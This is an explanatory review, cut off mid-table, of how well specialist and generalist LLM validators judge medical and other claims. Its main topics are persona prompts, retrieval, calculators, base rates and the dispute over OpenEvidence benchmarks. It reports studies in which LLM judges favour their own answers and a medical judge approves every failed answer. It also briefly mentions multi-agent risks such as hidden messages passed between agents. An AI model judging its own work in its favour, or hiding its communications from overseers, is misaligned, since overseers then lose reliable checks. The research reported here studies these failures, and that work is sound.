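# Specialist and generalist validator agents for security, safety and medical claims

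## What is a validator agent, and how can one be specialised?

A validator agent is an AI system that checks a claim from another AI system, or from a person, before anyone acts on it. Most validators today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. They receive the claim and instructions, and return a judgement. Researchers also call them judges, verifiers or auditors. People use them mainly because expert review is slow and expensive. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used one LLM to judge the output of another, 36 of them from 2025 or 2026.

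A generalist validator is a general-purpose model that checks claims from any domain. A specialist validator is a model adapted to a single domain, such as cardiology or software security. Developers can adapt a model in several quite different ways, some of which add much less expertise than one would expect of a human specialist.

"Agent" is also a loose term. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing, choosing actions, using tools and adjusting to feedback. A validator that looks up a guideline, runs a calculation and then decides fits this definition. Many validators in the literature are called agents even though they read the claim once and answer once.

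### Claims and verdicts

A claim is a statement that can be right or wrong and that someone may act on. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing the failures of clinical AI, gives the example of a doctor who asks an AI assistant what to prescribe for a four-year-old boy who weighs 17 kg and has a middle-ear infection. The assistant recommended the antibiotic amoxicillin "at standard dosing", which is too vague to be safe because children's doses depend on weight. A good answer would have specified 80–90 mg per kilogram per day, split into two doses, or roughly 1,360–1,530 mg a day for this boy.

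Now suppose the assistant does give a specific dose, 700 mg twice a day. That is a claim. A second agent, the validator, receives the claim with the boy's details and accepts or rejects it. Its decision is the verdict, and a rejection is a flag. The dose totals 1,400 mg a day, which is within the range, so the validator should accept it. If the assistant misplaces the decimal point and writes 7,000 mg, the validator should flag it.

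Some verdicts include more than a yes or no. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct step-by-step logs of clinical tasks in a simulated hospital record system and planted one error, such as a tenfold dose, in each of 416 copies. Each LLM judge returned a flag, its confidence, the step where it located the error and the type of error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used three verdicts: supported, refuted and unverifiable. The third is useful because no guideline contains this boy's weight. A validator that has only the guideline cannot confirm the 17 kg, and their system automatically marks patient details of that kind as unverifiable.

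Designers also have to decide what happens when a validator flags a problem. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one agent proposes a treatment and an auditor can ban the drug. If it does, the proposing agent has to find a safe alternative or state that none exists.

### Five ways to specialise a validator

Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 43 used judges with no medical specialisation. In the other six, developers specialised the judges in very different ways, from training them on further data to merely giving them an expert persona in their instructions.

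**A role instruction** is a sentence such as "you are a cardiologist" at the top of the model's instructions. It changes the model's tone, and often its caution and emphasis, but it adds no knowledge. Telling a model that it is a paediatrician will not supply the amoxicillin dose range for children if the model has not learned it. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. The pattern is milder on open-ended questions. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* and found that expert roles raised scores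 for depth of expertise, lowered them for clarity and did not improve accuracy.

Role instructions can still affect accuracy. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence to the instructions of five medical models, casting them as an emergency physician or nurse. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on emergency triage and fell by about 10 points on primary-care cases. The sentence probably changes how readily a model treats a case as urgent, which helps where most cases are urgent and hurts where they are not. Other wording can change verdicts just as much. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, one agent reviewed orders for blood cultures and another double-checked it. When the researchers kept the patients' notes the same but told the double-checker that the reviewer might be prone to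 error, it overrode the reviewer in nearly all cases.

**Further training** changes the model itself, as developers continue training a general model on medical papers, exam questions or clinical dialogues. This can add knowledge that the model can use in every later case. But the knowledge stops at the date of the training data and comes without a source that anyone can look up, and the model still does arithmetic by predicting text. Training also affects how the model answers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three small medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions and found nearly the same average risk scores. Two of the medical models, both trained further on biomedical text, mentioned high-risk drugs less often in a risky context but made more overconfident assertions. The third, trained on clinical instructions,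 gave less dosing advice and showed no rise in overconfidence. These models were answering patients, so the results apply to validators only by analogy. The evidence is mixed on whether medical training makes a model a better judge of medical claims.

**Retrieval** specialises a validator without changing its model. Before the validator gives a verdict, a search step finds relevant passages, such as the amoxicillin entry in a paediatric guideline, and adds them to the input. The knowledge can be as recent as the documents, and a person can check the passages. In an example from *ARCagent* (2026), a model without retrieval was asked about graded exercise therapy, a treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome, and presented it as established. It missed that NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines for England, had prohibited the therapy in 2021, and that guidelines disagree about it.

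A validator that retrieves reference documents can still misjudge claims that agree with them. Masimov and colleagues gave their validator the five best-matching passages from European cardiology guidelines for each claim, then audited all 606 of its first-pass refutations by hand. Only 284 were real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the validator had misjudged it. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the refutations were right, depending on the search setup, and restricting the search to the relevant guideline and section worked best. A stricter design turns the documents into a database first. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), separate agents extract dosages, interactions and contraindications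 from drug texts, and must store each fact with its original wording. Retrieval may help weak models more than strong ones. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prescribing errors and found that retrieval improved every model except the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-old model that went from 51% to 49%.

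**Domain tools** do one step of the work in place of the model. For the boy's prescription, the obvious tool is a dose calculator, which multiplies 17 by 80 and by 90 and gets the same answer every time. Goodell and colleagues, in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, compared retrieval, a general code interpreter and task-specific calculators. According to Ahn's summary, the calculators did best, cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% in agents built on GPT models. Results in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allow a direct comparison between calculators and further training. A small model trained on the task answered 69.46% of 1,100 cases correctly by itself. When the same base model was trained to pick the inputs out of the notes and passed them to calculators,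 it answered 86.73% correctly.

The calculator still depends on its inputs. If the boy's notes give his weight as 37 pounds and the model enters 37 kg, the calculator will return a range of 2,960–3,330 mg a day, about twice the right one, even though its arithmetic is correct. Of the 146 wrong answers that remained in the study by Zhong and colleagues, 80 came from misread notes. The other 66 came from the tools, which another LLM had written. One steroid converter searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", matched the wrong drug and returned 4.89 mg where the answer was 6.029 mg. The researchers had checked each tool on eight examples, and they note that this does not prove a tool correct.

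**An executable test** is a check that produces an observable result when run, such as a program that reproduces a software flaw. A calculator gives the validator a number to weigh, but a test can decide whether the claim is right without relying on the model's opinion. The model or its developers still have to choose the right test. Ghafouri wrote a program that checks an agent's log against fixed rules, one of which requires a laboratory result before certain drug orders. The program caught all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped the laboratory check, but none of the 60 cases with a wrong clinical code, because its rules did not cover codes.

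Developers often combine all of these. If they have to prioritise one, Ghafouri's experiment suggests choosing evidence. The study scored judges by how much more often they flagged faulty logs than the matching correct ones, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. Rewriting the instructions, even into a clinical safety checklist, changed the score by at most 0.10. Showing the judges what the hospital system had returned, as well as the agent's actions, raised it by 0.39.

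### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

A validator's sensitivity is the share of wrong or unsafe claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it lets through. A validator that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless, so neither number means much alone. Both numbers also depend on what a study counts as a hit. The blood-culture study reports a sensitivity of 77.4% and a specificity of 36.1%, but it counts appropriate orders as hits. In the terms used here, its agents flagged only 36.1% of the inappropriate orders and let 77.4% of the appropriate ones through.

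The base rate is the share of all incoming claims that are wrong or unsafe. It belongs to the stream of claims and not to the validator, and it has a surprisingly large effect on what a flag is worth. Suppose 10,000 claims come in, 2% of them are wrong, and the validator has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
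| Sound claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The validator raises 670 flags and 180 of them are right, which is 27%. Nearly three flags in four are false alarms, from a validator that sounds excellent on paper. The reason is that sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the sound claims is a bigger pile than 90% of the wrong ones. In general, with base rate b:

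share of flags that are right = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

When errors are rare, the share of flags that are right depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only from 27% to 29%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 65%. With the original validator and a base rate of 20%, 82% of flags would be right. Ghafouri did the same calculation for the best of six judges and found that 25% of its warnings would be right if 1% of actions were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

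False alarms can lead people to ignore warnings. Ong and colleagues note that doctors override as many as 95% of the alerts from older rule-based prescribing systems, partly because so many are irrelevant. Where a flag triggers an automatic rewrite, a false alarm can also introduce an error. Masimov and colleagues traced 75 distinct claims that their validator had refuted by mistake, and in 15 cases the rewriting step turned a correct claim into a wrong one.

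### What can settle a claim

All of these numbers presuppose that somebody can find out which claims were wrong. How they find out depends on the domain.

Security claims can often be tested by running code. If the claim is that a piece of code is exploitable, someone can write the exploit and see whether it works. A working exploit proves the claim, but a failed one is less conclusive because a better attacker might still get in.

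Medical claims can be checked against guidelines, expert judgement and later outcomes, and a single prescription can need all three. A calculator is enough to check whether 1,400 mg is the right multiple of 17 kg, and a current guideline is enough to check whether 80–90 mg per kilogram is the recommended range, provided no other guideline contradicts it. A clinician has to judge whether the boy has a bacterial ear infection, and clinicians differ. Li and colleagues report that on complex reasoning tasks physicians agree with each other about as much as they agree with an LLM judge. In one large benchmark, agreement scores ranged from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians and from 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physician. This disagreement limits how accurate anyone can show a medical validator to be. Later outcomes are noisy evidence. Many ear infections clear up without treatment, so the boy's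 recovery would not prove that the dose was right.

Claims about safety, such as the claim that an AI system will not cause serious harm once released, are often the hardest to settle. They cover situations that nobody has tried yet. One bad result can refute such a claim, but a thousand good ones only support it, and the check is needed before the outcome is known. Validators often have to rely on argument and indirect evidence, such as how the system behaved in tests, how its developers built it, and what happened with similar systems. Without a list of right answers, nobody can calculate a safety validator's sensitivity or specificity on real claims. Researchers can plant errors and count how many the validator catches, as Ghafouri did with prescriptions, but that measures performance only on the kinds of error they thought to plant.

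## Why send high-stakes claims to a domain-specific checker?

Routing claims to specialist validators takes more work than sending everything to one general model, because someone has to build each specialist, keep it current and decide which claims it gets. People give six reasons for doing it anyway when a mistake could injure a patient or let an attacker in. The reasons often appear together, but they have different premises, and some hold even if the specialist is less accurate than the generalist.

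### The specialist knows more

The simplest argument is that a validator needs domain knowledge to spot a wrong claim, and that further training supplies it. Supporters can point to small trained verifiers that have beaten larger general models. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model answered them all, and experts marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. The verifiers then had to reproduce the experts' marks, given the question, the reference and the model's answer.

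When the verifiers saw the full working but could write only eight tokens (words or parts of words), the best of the trained verifiers, xVerify-9B-C, was right 90.96% of the time and the best general model 85.34%. Eight tokens leaves little room for models that reason before they answer, and several general models produced no valid verdict. When the limit was raised to about 4,000 tokens, one of these, Qwen3-14B, scored 91.11% against xVerify's 90.86%. It did better in mathematics and physics and worse in chemistry and biology. Every other general model scored below 85%.

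These results date from July 2025. Developers had trained the xVerify models to compare answers with a reference in any subject, which makes them a different kind of specialist from a medical or security validator. Their lead therefore shows the value of practice at checking more than of knowing chemistry. The nearest successor, *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came two months later and introduced a harder set of 2,500 answers, 30% of them rewritten into equivalent forms. GPT-5, a far stronger general model than any in *VerifyBench*, scored 84.92% on this set, while the older xVerify-8B scored 75.16%. A newly trained verifier of the same size as xVerify-8B reached 86.28%, but its developers had also made the test and drew its training data from the same process.

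The evidence for medicine is more direct. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained three small models on 1,008 examples each to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The best scored 88.4 on the SciFact dataset, compared with 85.6 for GPT-4o and 77.9 for GPT-5, on a measure that weights the three verdicts equally. On HealthVer, which uses real health queries, it scored 65.2, compared with 53.2 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for GPT-5. The lead over GPT-4o on SciFact was not statistically significant, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

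The training also probably didn't add much medical knowledge. Every "insufficient" claim in SciFact comes with an empty evidence field, so a model can get that verdict right without reading the claim. GPT-4o labeled the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" as refuted, which is medically correct because statins lower cholesterol. The trained model labeled it "insufficient", which the dataset counts as correct. When Kumar tested the SciFact-trained models on HealthVer, where this shortcut does not work, their scores fell from 86–88 to 36–44. Models trained on HealthVer transferred better, but their best score on SciFact was 69.3, well below GPT-4o's score without fine-tuning.

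Not all trained validators are this brittle. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter biomedical checker that performs about as well as GPT-5 across five benchmarks. That is a good argument for using it to reduce costs, but equal performance doesn't show that it has more biomedical knowledge. Comparisons of whole medical systems also conflict. Physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) preferred a specialised tool to three leading general models, while *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a study with the opposite result.

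### The specialist has tools and sources that a generalist lacks

This argument is about tools, and it has better evidence. The clinical calculators that Goodell and colleagues tested helped both the GPT agents described earlier and weaker models. According to Ahn, the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% in agents built on LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. These agents made a quarter as many errors with calculators as the GPT agents did without them. Ahn concludes that validated tools should do the computing, while language models choose the tool and explain the result.

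Some of these tools are trained models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads electrocardiograms, another reads heart ultrasound data, and a general model receives their findings. The system had a 0.866 chance of ranking a high-risk heart patient above a low-risk one, compared with 0.801 for the best of six medical language models given the same patient data.

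A generalist can use a calculator too, and the general models in Goodell's study did. The result therefore supports giving the validator the right tool, and a separate specialist is just one way of doing so. This seems right to me for calculators, but less so for the heart models, which do something that text-based models are poor at.

Tools and sources also need checking. *AgentMD* used language models to turn published papers into more than 2,000 risk calculators. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their unit tests. Retrieval does not always help. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), the best system that searched PubMed for medical papers scored 0.431 out of 1 on judging biomedical claims. The best system without search scored 0.450, but it was also a larger model.

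### Each domain has its own standard of proof

A validator has to know what would show that a claim is right, and this differs even among school sciences. The experts who marked answers for *VerifyBench* treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer in chemistry, checked units and dimensions in physics, and accepted Latin or everyday names in biology. The differences are larger across professions. One working exploit can settle a security claim, but one successful treatment proves very little about a drug. Ahn warns against treating simulated cases, tests on old records and trials that change patients' care as equivalent evidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) interprets its own verifiability scores with caution because research fields vary so much in how they define and verify a fact.

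But a general model can follow a domain's standards if people write them down. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this, using one template for coding, robotics and medicine with a space for each domain's criteria. If a page of criteria captures the standard, the argument supports writing a better prompt. It supports using a specialist only where the standard is hard to state in advance, as in *VerifyBench*, where experts had to discuss disputed answers and revise their rules as they went along.

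### Each domain has its own costs of error

Suppose a validator puts the probability that a claim is wrong at p. Letting a wrong claim through costs M, and flagging a sound one costs F. Flagging is the cheaper choice on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an overdose is 99 times as bad as calling the pharmacist unnecessarily, the validator should flag any prescription with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Other uses need a higher threshold. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is about screening AI-generated discoveries for a few busy experts, where the error to avoid is discarding a rare valid one. If that is four times as bad as wasting an expert's time, the validator should reject a discovery only if it has more than an 80% chance of being wrong. When the verdicts serve only as rewards for training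 a model, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that a fairly error-prone verifier is sufficient.

The costs can even reverse which validator is better. Imagine 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of them unsafe:

| | Unsafe prescriptions missed | Sound prescriptions flagged | Total mistakes | Cost, if a miss equals 99 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 4 | 20 | 24 | 416 |
| Validator B | 1 | 59 | 60 | 158 |

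Validator B makes more than twice as many mistakes and is much the better choice.

However, one generalist could use a different threshold for each domain, but only if its probabilities are accurate. Ordinary LLM judges give coarse scores, and Kwok and colleagues found that theirs tied in about 27% of comparisons between two attempts at a coding task. They removed the ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. This gives a finer scale on which to place a threshold, but it does not guarantee that claims given a 1% chance of being wrong are wrong one time in a hundred. Somebody would have to check that separately in each domain.

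### A differently built checker makes different errors

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. Three of the six were medical models, and they showed the same bias. The study therefore supports using a different model as the checker, but it doesn't show that the checker should be a specialist.

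A check that does not depend on a model's reasoning differs even more. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) checked 3,241 programs with a panel of seven LLM judges and, separately, by running a fifth of the available tests. The panel was right 82.44% of the time and the tests 87.60%. One program used a compact formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. The formula was correct and the program passed the tests, but the panel rejected it by four votes to three, partly because one judge had made a mistaken derivation. The comparison favors the tests, because the full test suite also defined the right answer, so a partial run could never reject a correct program.

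Validators that are built differently can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine leading models on 2,005 questions about cancer care and found that, for 42% of the questions, none of the models gave the right answer. A specialist that starts from one of these models and trains on the same public literature may well have the same gaps.

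### A narrow checker is easier to test and hold to account

A dose checker for children's antibiotics takes a drug, a weight and a dose. Its developers can list the drugs, test the limits of every range and publish the error rate. Nobody can do that for a model that might receive any claim. Ahn argues that agents allowed to do more should require more evidence and oversight, and expects medicine to adopt constrained, auditable agents first.

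A fixed specialist can also be more predictable. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions, their 8-billion-parameter verifier lost less than one percentage point on each of two benchmarks, while one general model fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on the harder version of a benchmark. Three older specialist verifiers lost between 3.6 and 7.3 points on the same test, so training a specialist does not always make it stable. Kumar adds that commercial providers update their models without notice, so a hospital may not be using the model it tested. A hospital can run a small model on its own computers and keep it unchanged.

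Narrow models are easier to test, but the tests can still mislead. Kumar's models scored perfectly on SciFact's "insufficient" verdict because of the empty fields. A narrow model can also be hard to inspect. The most accurate system in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* was a small biomedical classifier that returns a verdict with no evidence, so an auditor has little to examine. A hospital that uses many narrow checkers also risks the failures of multi-agent systems that Ahn lists, including hidden messages between agents, confusion about which agent has authority, and responsibility so widely shared that it is unclear who should answer for an error.

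### The case against routing

General models improve quickly, and a specialist's lead can disappear before its developers finish testing it. Kwok and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two robot videos showed more progress on a task. Their general verifier, with no training on robots, chose correctly 87.4% of the time, while two models trained for the purpose scored 81.4% and 78.8%. The general model was several times larger, but how the researchers used it mattered more than its size, since the same model scored only 70.8% as an ordinary judge. In medicine the gain was smaller, with the success rate rising from 70.2% to 73.3% when the verifier chose among five attempts at each task in a simulated record system.

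Specialists also need maintenance. Guidelines change and attackers find new methods, and each change can make a specialist wrong without anyone noticing. Retraining can be very cheap (Kumar's models cost about 35 cents each), but collecting new examples with trustworthy answers and testing the validator again is expensive, and both have to be done for every domain.

Some claims also span more than one domain, such as the claim that a software flaw in an insulin pump could let a stranger give a patient a fatal dose. A security validator can check whether the flaw allows a change of dose, and a medical validator can check whether that dose would kill. Checking the whole claim requires combining their results, and a router that picks only one validator may return a confident verdict on half the claim. Even Wang and colleagues, who argue for specialists, say that such models lack reasoning across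 domains and use a generalist to coordinate them.

General models cannot yet reliably write a domain checker whenever one is needed, so there is still reason to maintain specialists. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 software and tool-use tasks and had them write programs to check solutions. In the main comparison, the programs by the top model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. In one banking task, its program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless, permitted look-up. A different threshold would not have helped, because the program was enforcing a rule that did not exist.

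### Which arguments need the specialist to be the better judge?

Only the argument from knowledge depends on the specialist being more accurate overall. The argument from tools depends on it being better on the claims its tools cover, so it doesn't matter if a dose calculator is useless for other claims. The argument from standards of proof depends on it applying the right standard, whatever its average score.

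The argument from costs can favour the less accurate validator, as the prescription example shows, and so can the argument from different errors. Suppose a generalist catches 90 of 100 wrong claims, and a specialist catches only 66, including 6 of the 10 that the generalist missed. The specialist is clearly worse on its own, but flagging every claim that either validator flags would catch 96, though it would also produce both sets of false alarms. Accountability requires a validator that is good enough and has a known error rate, and a hospital could reasonably prefer such a validator to a general model that is probably better but that nobody has tested on the hospital's prescriptions.

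A benchmark on which a generalist wins on average therefore weakens the argument from knowledge but does not affect most of the others. Five of the six arguments also give no reason to expect a specialist to win such a benchmark.

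## Do specialist systems judge medical claims better than generalist ones?

The evidence does not show that specialist systems generally judge medical claims better than generalist ones, and there is less of it than readers might expect from the public debate about medical AI. Few studies give a medical model and a general model the same medical claims to judge. The bigger dispute, over products such as OpenEvidence, is about which systems give doctors better answers, so it is only indirectly relevant to validators.

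The small specialist models from the Kumar and Med-V1 papers, which matched or beat GPT-5, were trained to check claims. Most medical models are trained to answer questions instead, and one of them proved useless when tested as a judge.

### A medical model that approved every failure

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers that people had already marked as bad. They took 40 published cases of rare disease and made five versions of each, removing more of the telling clues each time. They then gave all 200 versions to HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model with eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, to diagnose. Two doctors and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven scales, including whether the diagnosis was right, how well the model had weighed the alternatives and how clearly it wrote.

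The researchers picked 142 answers that had scored 0.25 or less out of 1 and gave them to four judges. Each judge saw the full case, the scoring guide, the answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more from a judge counted as approval.

| Judge | Kind of model | Valid verdicts | Failures approved | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Medical | 138 | 138 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 142 | 126 | 11.3% |
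| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General, trained to reason | 141 | 80 | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | 142 | 68 | 52.1% |

The medical model's sensitivity on these answers was zero. The Llama and DeepSeek judges are just as small and both flagged some failures, so size doesn't explain this. Missing knowledge doesn't either, since every judge was given the correct diagnosis. In one case the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of this, but its answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further down. The automated judges gave that diagnosis full marks, though the human experts scored it zero.

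GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of all failed answers but only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses. The overall rate is higher because a low score on any of the seven scales could count as a failure, and GPT-4o-mini approved 97.0% of the answers that had failed on weighing alternative diagnoses. It was fairly good at comparing a diagnosis with the answer key but very bad at noticing poor reasoning. The DeepSeek judge was stricter about reasoning, approving 33.3% of the answers that had failed on weighing alternatives, but it approved every answer that had failed on communication. HuatuoGPT approved everything on almost every scale, so its results look no better when broken down by scale.

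All 142 answers were failures, so the experiment can't measure specificity. HuatuoGPT and GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers, and each scored its own work more generously than the other judges did, by 0.096 for HuatuoGPT and 0.051 for GPT-4o-mini. All four judges are small models, and old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment shows that a model with medical training can fail to reject anything even when it has the right answer, but one medical model isn't enough to show that medical training makes judges lax. A plausible reason for the failure is that HuatuoGPT learned to solve cases, which is a different skill from marking somebody else's solution against a guide.

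### Telling a general model that it is a physician

The experiments on role instructions described earlier mostly tested models answering questions. Two studies from 2026 gave general models the role of a physician and had them judge medical answers.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general models also judged the same pairs of answers, with instructions that began "You are an expert US physician". The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked.

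The doctors ranked four systems on five criteria, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons. The study's rank correlations imply that, as judges, Gemini agreed with the doctors on 22 of these, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 12. A panel combining all three agreed on 14, while random guessing would average 15. Some of the disagreements hardly matter, because the doctors barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy. But GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the doctors had ranked last on every criterion.

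*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight general models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. The judges had the same physician role. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked the same text, so the answer's quality could not explain a difference.

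All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias remained when the judges had no scoring criteria, and it shrank by only 0.094 places when they knew which model had written each answer. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large.

Neither study ran the same judges without the one-sentence role, so neither can show what effect it had. Even with the role, the models did not rank answers as doctors do, and they still favored their own.

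### General models beat the medical products

Most evidence on current specialist products concerns the answers they give. OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors that retrieves medical literature before it answers, and UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference. Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared both with general models. The first version of their study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer general models and 100 questions clinicians had asked during their work.

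The scores on the public benchmarks come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the scores on the clinicians' questions come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

| System | MedQA, 500 exam questions | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
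| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did best on all three tests, although Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was only three questions out of 500. On the clinicians' queries, the specialist products did about as well as the free AI summary at the top of a Google search.

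The two public benchmarks are the weakest part of the study because their questions and answers are available online, so general models may have trained on them. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says his company chose not to train on such material (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). His objection is fair, but OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*).

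OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model did all the grading in the first version of the study. After a reviewer objected, the researchers switched to a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models being tested. This is only a partial fix, given what Ansari and colleagues found about self-preference. OpenEvidence also complained that the benchmark rewards arbitrary style choices, citing an example in which it lost 20% for not using a particular email header.

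The researchers accepted much of this criticism and now treat the clinicians' queries as their main evidence. Clinicians had sent these queries to NYU's private version of GPT, so they were not public. Twelve doctors scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written each one. Three of them scored each answer, and all twelve rated the general models above the two clinical tools.

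OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. The researchers concluded that its problem was communication, not knowledge, but their own error counts make this doubtful. Of the 52 faults they counted in the doctors' notes on OpenEvidence's low-scoring answers, only 13 were for disorganised writing, while 15 were for missing clinical content and 12 for missing safety-critical information. GPT-5.2 and Claude had four safety-critical omissions each, and Gemini had two. The notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are rough. The doctors did not mark any system's answers as harmful significantly more often than the others'.

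The researchers typed questions into the clinical tools by hand through a browser, where hidden settings may shape the answer, but queried the general models through a programming interface (API). They said the clinical tools offered no public API. They queried the clinical tools partly in autumn 2025 and partly in February 2026, but queried all the general models in February 2026, so some of the benchmark results may compare older clinical tools with newer general models.

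OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU researchers' paper. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company alleged that the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that his team had disclosed its interests as the journal requires and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the test on clinicians' queries, because the researchers had published only sample questions.

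### OpenEvidence beats the general models

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. The researchers published it less than two weeks later. Their question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. The 149 doctors who graded the answers saw two unlabeled answers at a time, mostly to questions from their own specialty.

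The study reports a "win difference", which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for the quality of its sources. Doctors could call two answers equal, so the win difference doesn't show how often each system won. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy falls from 25 points to 10.

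| | NYU study, clinicians' queries | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to NYU's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
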